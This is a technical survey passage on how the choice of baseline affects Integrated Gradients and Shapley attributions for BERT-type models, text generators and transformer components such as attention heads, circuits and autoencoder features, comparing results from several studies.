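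In all nine combinations of model and dataset, DIG did worse than plain IG when both used mask tokens as the baseline. In every case, changing IG's baseline from padding to mask tokens also helped more than changing its path to DIG's. Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of word embeddings matters less than Sanyal and Ren thought.

SIG had better log-odds than IG in eight of the nine settings with masks and in all nine with padding. This is less surprising given that SIG's scores are the effects of masking single words and the test also removes words. It is still evidence that the effects of removing single words are a good guide to which fifth of the words to remove together.

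The method is slow as Enguehard runs it, because it needs a separate path for every word. Explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT on one GPU. Cutting the number of steps from 50 to 10 changed BERT's log-odds on SST2 from −1.19 to −1.14. That is still better than the −1.00 of IG with 250 steps, which takes about as long as the 10-step version on a 25-word sentence. Running the model once per word, with that word masked, would take even less compute.

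### Uniform Discretized IG

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (UDIG), also use paths through nearby words but try to keep them close to the straight line from a mask token to the input word. UDIG places equally spaced points on that line, picks a real word near each point using either of DIG's two rules, and adjusts the word's coordinates as DIG does. In theory, UDIG has the same properties as DIG.

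Sinha Roy and Kundu justify the mask baseline by comparing the model's outputs on inputs made entirely of masks or entirely of padding:

| Input | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| All masks | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline on which the model's output is close to zero. Mask baselines meet this recommendation for longer inputs, but for a one-token text they are hardly better than padding. The length of the text therefore also changes the total that IG's scores must add up to.

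UDIG had better (more negative) log-odds than IG and DIG for both BERT and DistilBERT on all three review datasets. On SST2, DistilBERT's log-odds were −0.95 for IG, −1.23 for DIG and −1.65 for UDIG. The gains were small for a BERT model that finds answers in a passage. Masking the highest-scoring half of the tokens lowered the probability of the answer's first token by 0.742 with UDIG, 0.732 with IG and 0.724 with DIG.

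The comparison between UDIG and IG changes both the path and the baseline. UDIG uses masks, while the IG results on SST2 match Sanyal and Ren's padding results to three decimal places. Enguehard's plain IG with masks had better log-odds than UDIG in five of the six settings that both papers cover, including DistilBERT on SST2, where it scored −1.96. The two papers used different samples of IMDB reviews, which makes the comparison rough for that dataset, but the overall pattern suggests that most of UDIG's apparent advantage came from the mask token.

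UDIG's numerical accuracy is also poor. Its median completeness error was between 15 and 31 per cent, even after one round of inserted midpoints. DIG's was between 30 and 110 per cent in the same tests, far above the 4.9 per cent average that Sanyal and Ren reported for DistilBERT on SST2. The number of neighbours may explain part of this gap, since Sanyal and Ren's error rose to 21 per cent when they searched only 10 neighbours. With 30 points, UDIG takes six times as long as IG. Plain IG with a mask baseline, or masking one word at a time, is the better choice on the evidence from these small classifiers.

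## How far token attributions move when the baseline changes

Enguehard found that replacing padding with mask tokens improved IG's deletion results more than changing its path did. A deletion test measures how good a ranking of tokens is but doesn't show how many tokens changed places. Rank correlations between the scores from two baselines, or the overlap between their top tokens, would show this directly, but few studies report either. Most hold the model and text fixed, change the baseline, and count how many of the top tokens belong to a target set, such as words that people marked as important.

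Such counts still give a minimum for how much the top-$k$ list changes. Suppose a fraction $P_A$ of the top $k$ tokens under baseline A belong to the target set, and a fraction $P_B$ under baseline B. If $P_A$ is larger, at least a fraction $P_A-P_B$ of the tokens in A's list are missing from B's. If the two fractions are equal, the lists may be identical or very different.

### Planted shortcuts

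Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested attribution methods on classifiers whose decisive tokens they knew, because they had planted them. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Choose a shortcut, which is a rule that gives the label from one or two invented tokens.
2. Copy random texts from a real dataset, insert the invented tokens at random positions, and set each label according to the rule. Adding these texts makes the dataset 20 per cent larger.
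3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both models on texts that all contain the shortcut. The first should be right almost every time, and the second should do no better than guessing.
5. Rank the tokens of these texts with each attribution method and check whether the planted tokens come first.

Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single invented token determines the label. In the "token in context" version, that token determines the label only if a second invented token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, whichever of two invented tokens comes first determines the label. The last two depend on interactions, since neither token predicts the label alone. The researchers also inserted one token of the pair into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, to stop the models from treating every text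 with an invented token as a special case.

The nine test sets covered three shortcuts in each of three datasets: SST2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. BERT models trained on the mixed data classified at least 99.7 per cent of the texts in every set correctly, compared with 50 per cent for models trained on the original data, so the models trained on mixed data had learned the shortcuts. Other words in a review may also support its label, in which case the planted token may not deserve to rank first, but Bastings and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the experiment with shortcuts that contradicted the original label.

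The main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens among the $k$ top-ranked tokens, where $k$ is 1 when one token is planted and 2 when two are. A precision of 0.5 on a pair can mean that the method always finds one token and always misses the other.

They ran IG in eight configurations, which combined a zero or mask baseline, the logit or the probability as the output, and 100 or 1,000 steps. They also tried padding. The table shows the precision for BERT, averaged over the three datasets for each shortcut:

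| Baseline | Output | Steps | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Logit or probability | 100 or 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mask | Logit | 100 or 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mask | Probability | 100 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mask | Probability | 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Padding | Logit | 100 or 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
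| Padding | Probability | 100 or 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Some effects are larger than the averages suggest. For the top-ranked token in IMDB reviews, the logit scores had a precision of 0.99 with masks as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding, so the top-ranked token must have differed between masks and padding in at least 71 per cent of the reviews. In the short sentences of SST2, padding did best with 0.79, followed by masks with 0.71 and zeros with 0.29.

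Mask baselines matched or beat zero baselines on all nine sets when the output was the logit, but beat them on only four when it was the probability, even with 1,000 integration steps. So a recommendation to use mask baselines depends on which output is being explained. This fits the earlier finding that tokens can interact in the probability even where they do not interact in the logit.

The number of steps hardly mattered. With a zero baseline, IG had exactly the same precision as input times gradient on every set, for both outputs and both numbers of steps. Layer normalisation could explain this. Suppose that everything entering BERT's first normalisation shrinks towards zero along the path. At the point $\alpha$, each token's term in the IG sum is then about $1/\alpha$ times its value at the real text, as long as the shrunken vector is still large compared with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. All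 tokens share this factor, so adding up a thousand terms ranks the tokens in the same order as a single gradient does. The output also hardly changes between these points, so the logit and the probability give the same ranking. Bastings and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, their zero-baseline results describe a failed approximation of IG, not the exact IG scores.

The second model was an LSTM, which reads text one word at a time and has no attention. The baseline made little difference for this model. With the logit as the output, the average precision was 0.88 for zeros, 0.84 for the unknown token and 0.82 for padding. IG's sensitivity to the baseline was therefore mostly a problem with BERT, at least on these tasks.

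LIME, which hides whole tokens as KernelSHAP does, was also less sensitive. With 3,000 masked copies of each text, its average precision on BERT was 0.83 when the unknown token replaced the hidden words and 0.78 when the mask token did. The largest difference was on one SST2 set, where precision was 0.88 with the unknown token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown token worked better because it appeared during fine-tuning, whereas the mask token appeared only in pretraining.

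For BERT, the best method for finding a planted word uses no baseline. It scores each token by the length of its gradient vector, and it clearly beat every version of IG, with an average precision of 0.98. However, its scores have no sign and do not add up to a meaningful total.

All these figures come from a single training run per model, so differences of a few points mean little. The experiment also makes clear answers more likely, because one or two tokens completely determine the label. In ordinary text, many words each contribute a little, and changing the baseline can change their ranking when no one can say which ranking is right.

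### Later comparisons on BERT-type models

Bartička's master's thesis, *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers* (2023), compared baselines on four BERT models of different sizes that classified sentences from film reviews and three models that assigned Czech news articles to categories. He ran IG with 50 steps and four baselines: zeros, padding, the mean embedding, and a "neutral" text. For the film reviews, the model gave the neutral text a probability of about one half of being positive. For the news articles, each category had its own neutral text, which the model gave a probability below 1 per cent of belonging to that category.

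The first four rows of the table cover film reviews and show how often the top-scoring token was the word that human annotators had rated as most strongly supporting the sentence's sentiment. The last three rows cover news articles and show the share of an article's keywords, which are words closely associated with its category, that were among the top five tokens. Each figure is an average over three trained copies of the model.

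| Model | Zero | Padding | Mean embedding | Neutral text | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| BERT-medium | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| BERT-small | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| BERT-mini | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Czert (Czech) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| MiniLMv2 (Czech) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
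| small-e-czech (Czech) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Bartička concludes that zeros are a safe default, since they were never far behind the best baseline. Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. For BERT-base with padding, for example, the standard deviation across the three trained copies was 0.056, more than the difference between padding and zeros.

The neutral text did much worse than the other baselines on film reviews, which is evidence against choosing a baseline only because its prediction is neutral. IG compares each token of the sentence with the word in the same position in the neutral text, so the token's attribution mixes the effects of both.

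The gap between the best and worst baselines was 0.19 for BERT-base and 0.12 for BERT-mini. Larger models may be more sensitive to the baseline, but four models are too few to establish this, and BERT-base also differed from the others in its training and tokenizer.

Agreement with annotators is an imperfect measure of whether an explanation is accurate. Bartička assumes that a word has the same sentiment in every sentence and acknowledges that this ignores negation. If a model classifies "not good" as negative because of "not", an accurate explanation can still differ from the annotations on which word matters.

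He also varied the token that KernelSHAP puts in place of missing words. With 200 masked copies per sentence, the match rate for BERT-base was 0.37 with the padding token, 0.36 with the mask token and 0.34 with the unknown token. Across the four film-review models, the best and worst tokens differed by at most 0.04, and no token was consistently best. In his final runs on BERT-base, increasing the number of copies from 200 to 500 raised the rate from 0.37 to 0.40. So for short sentences, sampling error mattered about as much as the choice between these three tokens. He did not test ordinary words or whole alternative sentences as baselines, so these results do not show that KernelSHAP is insensitive to baselines in general.

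Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed recent comparison of baselines in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They used BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that scores how much a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. Their data were 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from IMDB reviews, 1,335 sentences from accounts of verbal abuse, and 300 very short tweets. They ran IG with 300 steps. For the baselines, they replaced the word embeddings with zeros, masks, padding or the mean embedding, but kept the original embeddings of the special tokens at the start and end of the text.

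Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the highest-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency is how much it changes when only those words remain. On both measures, the four baselines gave nearly the same curves on all four datasets. The mask baseline was consistently the worst by a small but statistically significant margin, and the other three were practically equivalent. The results appear only as graphs without numerical values, so the margin cannot be quantified.

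With the mask baseline, IG scores summed most closely to the total that completeness requires, but deletion results were the worst. The zero baseline had the second most accurate sums, ahead of padding and the mean embedding. Using more than 50 steps did not change the deletion curves, but the completeness error kept falling until about 300 steps.

Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros as the baseline, partly because BERTAgent's output on them was closest to zero at almost every text length. This criterion is more meaningful for BERTAgent than for a text generator, because a score of zero means the text has no agency in either direction. Sinha Roy and Kundu had used the same criterion to prefer masks to padding, but did not test zeros.

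The three studies reach conflicting results on mask baselines. Masks did better than zeros in the shortcut tests on BERT with logits, and better than padding in Enguehard's deletion tests, which included a RoBERTa model. On BERTAgent, they did worse than both. The studies differ in model, task and measure, and may also differ in how they treat position embeddings, which determines whether a zero baseline runs into the layer normalisation problem. The evidence supports comparing baselines on the model at hand rather than ranking them in general.

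Similar deletion curves also do not imply similar scores. Two baselines can distribute credit differently among the ten most important words of a tweet and still lead to the same output once all ten are deleted. Rank correlations between the four sets of scores would have shown how far the scores moved, but Aghababaei and colleagues do not report any.

### Text generators

There is very little evidence of this kind for decoder models, the left-to-right text generators that most people now use. Researchers who apply IG to them usually use only one baseline. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses zeros, with 50 steps, to find which words lead Phi-3 models to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. *Noiser* (2025) also uses zeros when it compares attribution methods for language models. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language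 Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the default baseline in the Captum software library. For a related method, the same paper replaces every token ID with 0. This ID is the unknown token in Llama-2's vocabulary and an exclamation mark in Phi-2's, so the two models get different baselines.

Shapley estimates also vary with the baseline. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) replaces missing words with mask tokens when it studies defences for classifiers, and with spaces when it studies defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training.

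Nguyen's experiment on OLMoE-1B-7B comes closest to measuring this shift directly. He changed the baseline only for the words the model had already generated, and the prompt tokens' new scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with their old ones. Changing the prompt tokens' own baseline as well could move their scores further.

*Jacobian Scopes* describes a distortion that may come from the zero baseline. In one example, IG gave very large scores to tokens near the start of the text and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction. The paper attributes this to large gradients close to the baseline, where the inputs look least like text, and concludes that IG performs poorly on large language models. But the paper tested only a zero baseline, so the example doesn't show whether a different one would have helped.

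The paper scores a token by the length of its vector of IG values instead of their sum, which may have made the problem worse. Large positive and negative values near a zero baseline cancel in a sum but not in a length. In the earlier example of a simplified normalisation, shrinking $\varepsilon$ left the sum of the two IG scores unchanged but would have doubled the length of their vector, from 4.3 to 8.7.

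Datta, Wang and colleagues (2025) are much more favourable to IG in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They report that, for prompts containing worked examples, IG reliably captures how much each example influences the prediction. Later examples generally receive higher scores, which agrees with results from methods that do not use gradients but appears to conflict with the early-token distortion in *Jacobian Scopes*. However, they scored whole examples rather than single tokens, and their abstract does not name a baseline or mention comparing baselines, so the apparent conflict is not evidence about the effect of the baseline.

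A version of the shortcut test already exists for text generators. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses prompts in which most examples fit more than one rule and a single example shows which rule is right. An attribution method should give that example the highest score. One simple method did best, and gradient-based methods generally became harder to use as the models grew. The experiment compares methods, but running IG on the same prompts with several baselines would provide much of the missing evidence.

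### Separating the baseline from the method

Two lists of scores can also disagree because they come from different methods. Bartička's results allow the methods to be compared with the baseline fixed to padding. On BERT-base, the top-scoring token matched the annotators' top word in 26 per cent of sentences with IG and in 37 per cent with KernelSHAP. On the three smaller BERT models, the two methods' match rates were within 2 percentage points of each other.

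On the Czech articles, IG placed 23 to 30 per cent of the keywords among the top five tokens, and KernelSHAP placed 11 to 14 per cent. Much of this gap is probably sampling error. The articles averaged 292 tokens, so with 200 masked copies KernelSHAP had fewer copies than scores to estimate, and it improved when Bartička raised the number to 500. The gap between IG and KernelSHAP in the deletion tests by Leemann and colleagues is also a difference between methods, and it too does not show how either would respond to a new baseline.

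The choice of baseline may affect which method looks better. Sequential IG beat plain IG in almost all of Enguehard's tests, which used padding and masks as baselines. Aghababaei and colleagues ran both methods with a baseline of zeros. Sequential IG took ten times as long and did better only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. The two studies also used different measures, which could explain the different results, so they don't prove that the baseline was responsible.

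A single figure comparing attributions can combine many differences. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, examined a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. A short prompt with a mask token follows each transcript, and the model fills in a word such as "healthy" or "dementia". They averaged each word's IG scores over all transcripts and listed the ten most positive and ten most negative words. They compared these with scores from Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that first divides credit between groups of tokens and then within them.

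Integrated Gradients (IG) and Partition SHAP gave the same sign to only 11 of the 20 words, compared with an average of 10 expected by chance. Their rank correlation was 0.362. Both methods counted "reach" towards dementia, but "cookies" had an average score of +0.113 with IG and −0.023 with Partition SHAP.

These figures do not isolate the effect of a baseline, because the IG scores are averages over five training runs of the model, while the SHAP scores come from one. For "cookies", the IG average had a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs, which is larger than the average itself, so IG might also have given a negative score in some runs. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde do not list a baseline for IG among their settings, so it is also unclear whether the two methods represented missing words in the same way. They present the comparison as a check on whether their findings depend on the attribution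 method. It shows that findings about individual words do, but it cannot show why.

### Effect sizes

The next table collects the main results. Its last column gives the share of places in the top-token list that changed, or the smallest share consistent with the results.

| Study | Model and data | What differed | Result | Top places that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | BERT, nine shortcut sets | IG on logits: zero or mask | Precision 0.44 or 0.65 | At least 22% |
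| Bastings and colleagues | BERT, single token in IMDB | IG on logits: padding or mask | Precision 0.28 or 0.99 | At least 71% |
| Bastings and colleagues | LSTM, nine shortcut sets | IG on logits: padding or zero | Precision 0.82 or 0.88 | At least 5% |
| Bartička | BERT-base, film reviews | IG: neutral text or zero | Match rate 0.10 or 0.29 | At least 19% |
| Bartička | BERT-base, film reviews | KernelSHAP: unknown token or padding | Match rate 0.34 or 0.37 | At least 4% |
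| Enguehard | DistilBERT, SST2 | IG: padding or mask | Log-odds −0.95 or −1.96 | Unknown |
| Aghababaei and colleagues | RoBERTa, four datasets | IG: zero, mask, padding or mean | Nearly equal curves, masks slightly worse | Unknown |
| Nguyen | OLMoE-1B-7B, factual questions | IG: baseline of the model's earlier words | Rank correlation 0.63 | Nearly half of the top five |
| Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde | BERT, dementia transcripts | IG or Partition SHAP, and training runs | Rank correlation 0.362, 11 of 20 signs agree | Unknown |

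The three rows from Bastings and colleagues are directly comparable because they use the same protocol and measure. The effect is much larger for BERT than for the LSTM. Bartička's two rows use the same model and target but different baselines, so they cannot show that KernelSHAP is less sensitive than IG to the same change.

Comparing Bastings and colleagues with Bartička is riskier. The minimum in the last column cannot exceed the higher of the two precision figures, so for Bartička's BERT-base with IG it would be at most 29 per cent even if every top token had changed. The minimum can be much higher with a planted shortcut, because a good method finds the shortcut almost every time.

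The two rank correlations are not comparable, because Nguyen's is for tokens within individual prompts after one part of the baseline changed, while the dementia figure is for 20 words, averaged over many transcripts, after both the method and the training runs changed. Log-odds are comparable only between tests that use the same model, texts and way of removing words.

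## Baselines for attributions to components inside a transformer

Researchers also use IG and Shapley values to score parts of the model itself, such as attention heads, feed-forward layers and single neurons. The features are activations, the numbers that these components output on a given prompt, and the baseline is another set of activations. To compute the value function $v(S)$, researchers ablate the components outside $S$, which means replacing their outputs with baseline values. The components in $S$ compute their outputs as usual from the inputs they receive.

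### Zero, average or contrasting activations

The usual baselines are zero, the component's average activation over a dataset, and its activation on a contrasting prompt. To see how they differ, suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" and we want to explain its logit for "Paris" minus its logit for "Rome". One head's output, $h_1$, is 1 if the prompt asks for a capital and 0 otherwise. Another head's output, $h_2$, is 1 for France and −1 for Italy. The logit difference is $2h_1h_2$, which is 2 for this prompt.

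In the dataset used for the averages, half the prompts ask for a capital, and the two countries are equally common. IG and the Shapley value then agree on these scores:

| Baseline | Baseline activations | Total to explain | Capital head | Country head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Dataset average | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "The capital of Italy is" | (1, −1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
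| "The currency of France is" | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The capital head is equally active on the French and Italian prompts, so it gets zero attribution when the Italian prompt is the baseline, as the word "capital" did earlier. But the model would have no preference between "Paris" and "Rome" if the head's output were zero.

Zero has a clearer meaning as a baseline for a component's output than for a word embedding. Each component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so setting that output to zero is equivalent to deleting the component. But if a head outputs roughly the same vector on every text, later layers may depend on that vector as a constant. Zero ablation removes the constant, while average ablation keeps it and removes only what is specific to the prompt.

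Zero and average baselines can also be inconsistent between layers. *Interpretability*, a 2024 post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that recommends IG for hidden layers, points out that the average output of a layer often differs from its output on the average input. As with the mean embedding, this means that the credit assigned in one layer doesn't add up to the activations that the next layer's scores start from. Zero has the same problem if a layer's output on zero is not zero. A contrasting prompt avoids this problem because a single run of the model produces all the baseline activations.

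Apollo Research favours IG because activations have no natural set of coordinates. It argues in a post that, among methods that integrate gradients along a path, only the straight line gives sensible scores however the coordinates are rotated. This argument supports the path but does not determine the baseline, and Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose one.

### From patching to edge attribution

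Activation patching is the most direct way to score a component against a contrasting prompt. It runs the model on the original prompt, replaces the component's activation with the one from the contrasting prompt, and records the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once by multiplying each difference in activation by a gradient. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that this is the same method as input times gradient.

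In 2024, Hanna and colleagues extended the idea to edge attribution patching with IG (EAP-IG). An edge is a connection between two components. Because a component reads the sum of earlier outputs, the edge from $u$ to $w$ is the part of $w$'s input that comes from $u$. Its score is

$$(h_u-h'_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial r_w}\bigg|_{x'+\frac km(x-x')},$$

where $h_u$ and $h'_u$ are the activations of $u$ on the original and contrasting prompts, and $r_w$ is the input to $w$. The gradients come from blends of the two prompts' embeddings, so the concerns about blended text apply here too.

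The formula is not exact IG because activations do not always change at a constant rate when the embeddings do. Suppose the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, a component outputs $h=x^2$, and the model outputs $h^2$. The model's output rises by 1, but multiplying the total change in $h$ by the average gradient gives only $\int_0^1 2x^2\,dx=2/3$. A method called conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in $h$ at that step and sums the products, which gives 1.

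*Matryoshka attribution* tested the node version of the shortcut and conductance on MIB, the benchmark for locating responsible components. They scored almost the same on average, 0.82 and 0.83, but differed on individual tasks. For addition with Llama 3.1 8B, the shortcut scored 0.48 and conductance 0.26.

In their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, which are graphs of learned features and the connections between them, Marks and colleagues applied IG to the features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector from a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero on any given text. Each number measures how strongly one learned direction is present in the vector. Many of these directions are easier to interpret than single neurons because they tend to correspond to one recognisable pattern in text.

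IG is useful for attributing to connections between features because there are so many of them. With $d$ features in each of two adjacent layers, ablating every pair separately takes about $d^2$ runs, while IG takes about $d$ times the number of integration steps. If the analyst needs the effect of only one feature, ablating that feature takes less compute and is exact.

### How the type of ablation changes measured circuit quality

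A circuit is a set of components that is supposed to produce a behaviour without help from the others. To test one, researchers keep its components, ablate the rest, and compute

$$\text{faithfulness}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\emptyset)}{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}.$$

A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model gets 0, and one that matches the full model gets 1. The type of ablation determines both $v(S)$ and $v(\emptyset)$. In the two-head example, a circuit that contains only the country head has a faithfulness of 0 with zero ablation, because the logit difference is 0 whether or not the circuit is present. With average ablation, its faithfulness is $1/2$. With the Italian prompt, the ablated capital head still outputs 1, so the circuit gives the full difference of 2 and its faithfulness is $(2+2)/(2+2)=1$. The same circuit can therefore seem useless, partly adequate or perfect, so a faithfulness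 figure means little unless researchers report the type of ablation.

A component's score also depends on whether researchers remove it from the complete model or restore it to an ablated one. The two procedures agree for an additive model. Otherwise they can differ, because restoring a component alone measures only its own dividend, while removing it measures the sum of all dividends that include it. If a behaviour requires three components together, restoring any one of them has no effect, but removing any one destroys the behaviour.

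*Matryoshka attribution* tested rankings based on removing components and rankings based on restoring them on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB, using contrasting prompts for the ablations. Its main measure, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows from almost nothing to the whole model. The average CPR was 1.15 for removal and 0.28 for restoration, and a random ranking scored about 0.25. The gap between removal and restoration is further evidence that components interact strongly.

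### Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients on the benchmark

The next table gives validation results for rankings of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, averaged over the same 12 combinations. Compactness, the other measure, records how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight than CPR does.

| Method | Backward passes per example | CPR | Compactness |
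|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| IG, 5 steps | 5 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 10 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| IG, 30 steps | 30 | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 1.31 | 0.46 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 1 | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Expected Gradients matched 30-step IG with a thirtieth of the computation per example. The method normally averages over many baselines, but this version took its baselines from the same contrasting prompts as IG. It differed from IG only in using one random point on each path instead of a fixed series of points. The comparison therefore tests a more efficient way to compute the average gradient and does not test a change of baseline.

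Increasing the number of IG steps from 5 to 10 made a large difference on some tasks. On a task where Qwen2.5-0.5B must identify which person in a sentence receives something, IG's score rose from 0.25, the level of a random ranking, to 1.37. A handful of steps was clearly too few here, whereas extra steps often made little difference in the tests on token attributions. The weaker and stronger gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly and disagreed mainly about feed-forward layers.

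The last row is the paper's own method, which learns its scores by gradient descent. Each training step draws a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the top-ranked components, moves the others towards their activations on the contrasting prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. With ordinary gradient descent, the first step gives, on average, IG scores weighted towards the middle of the path, with the mean score subtracted. Later steps improve the ranking, but the scores do not satisfy completeness.

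The learned method's advantage depends on the measure. When the methods ranked edges instead of whole components, it had a CPR of 6.59, compared with 1.59 for Expected Gradients. But Expected Gradients did better on compactness (0.94 against 0.83), although another setting of the learned method reached 0.95. A CPR far above 1 means that the circuits score the right answer above the wrong one by a much larger margin than the full model does, which can happen when they leave out components that favour the wrong answer. Such circuits do the task well but do not accurately reproduce the model.

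### Baselines within a single layer

A transformer layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step, and each needs a baseline. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, used 1,700 sentences to examine how the choice of baselines affects IG in BERT-base. They computed how much each token's vector contributes to each attention head's output, and how much each head contributes to each token's vector in the next layer. They multiplied these scores and summed over heads to get token-to-token scores for the layer, then compared these with the scores from applying IG to the whole layer at once. A smaller distance between the two sets of scores means the two steps fit together better.

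Two baselines were compared for attention. One was zero, and the other replaced every token's vector with a copy of the target token's vector. The second baseline leaves the target token unchanged and so gives it a score of zero, which is why some versions of the method estimate its score from the zero-baseline results or the attention weights instead. For the feed-forward step, the baselines were zero and the attention output at the start of the path. When all tokens are copies of the target, attention averages identical value vectors, so that output is the target token's own value vector.

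The choice of feed-forward baseline changed the distance by at most 0.001 across all the comparisons. When the whole-layer calculation used copies of the target token, for example, the distance was 0.214 with either feed-forward baseline. The attention baseline mattered slightly more. When the whole-layer calculation used zeros, the distance was 0.777 with zeros for attention and 0.769 with copies of the target token and an estimated self-score. However, Suzuki and colleagues list only the three best combinations for each whole-layer baseline, so poorer choices may have had larger effects.

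The figures of 0.214 and 0.769 use different whole-layer scores as their standard, so they do not show that copies make a better baseline than zeros. The test also measures only whether two IG calculations agree, and both could still be poor estimates of the effect of ablating a head.

### Autoencoder features and steering

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores with the effects of changing autoencoder features directly. They ran GPT-2 Small on sentences from film reviews and used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for the seventh layer. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a sentence's sentiment from these features. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network with 32 hidden units. They then used SHAP and IG to score each feature's contribution to each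 probe's output.

For the main test, they used the 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5 per cent of sentences. They steered each feature by raising its activation at the last token, and recorded how the model's logit for "wonderful" changed relative to its logit for "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the scores and these effects. "Size" ignores signs, "direction" includes them, and asterisks mark results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

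| Probe | Scores | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and IG | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | IG | 0.278* | −0.046 |

SHAP and IG share a row for the linear probe because their scores are identical. A linear probe is an additive model, so with the same baseline $b$ both methods give feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j-b_j)$, where $w_j$ is its weight. Xie and Al-Moubayed used 100 background sentences as baselines for SHAP and the average of those sentences for IG. The scores still match because, in a linear model, averaging the scores over the baselines gives the same result as averaging the baselines first. Since the agreement follows from algebra, it is not evidence that either method is right.

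For the neural network, the SHAP and IG rankings by size had a correlation of 0.617. Part of the disagreement may come from the baseline, because averaging before applying a nonlinear function can give a different result from averaging afterward.

The poor results for direction also have a likely explanation in the baseline. The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 test sentences. For the linear probe, each is

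$$\Phi_j=w_j(\bar x_j-\mu_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average activation over the test sentences and $\mu_j$ its average over the 100 background sentences. Both groups are random samples from the same collection, so the expected difference is zero, and its sign depends on which sentences happened to be in each sample. The score can therefore have the opposite sign to the probe's weight by chance. With a zero baseline, it would be $w_j\bar x_j$, which always has the sign of the weight because these activations are never negative.

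The same cancellation affects exact Shapley values for any model. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every score, so when both come from the same distribution, the average score tends to zero. The failure on direction is therefore weak evidence about SHAP or IG with other baselines.

Scores for individual sentences avoid this cancellation, since an active feature usually exceeds its average. In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed set active features to zero one at a time in 100 sentences. The correlation between each sentence's signed scores and the effects of zeroing averaged 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. The averaged scores did much worse, at −0.31 and −0.44.

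The results for size are not very robust. When steering changed every token instead of only the last, the correlations for the neural network fell to 0.210 for SHAP and 0.152 for IG, and neither was significant. The scores describe a probe, but the test measures changes in GPT-2's own logits. A feature may help a probe classify sentiment even if it has little effect on GPT-2's choice between "wonderful" and "awful", so a weak correlation does not prove that the scores describe the probe badly.

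In another experiment, they edited sentences and checked whether the scores were higher for features whose activation had changed. When they added a clause with a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

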